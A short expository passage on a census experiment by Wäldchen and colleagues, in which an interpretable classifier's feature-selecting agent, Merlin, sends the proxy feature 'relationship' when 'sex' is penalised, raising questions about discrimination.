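Something similar happened in the census experiment. Wäldchen and colleagues had first removed two features that correlate strongly with sex, "marital status" and "relationship". When they put these back, required soundness and applied the larger penalty for sending "sex", Merlin mostly sent "relationship", and the system still picked out men with a completeness of 71%. This is consistent with the theory, because "relationship" is informative about sex. The researchers leave it to society to decide whether using such a feature counts as discrimination.
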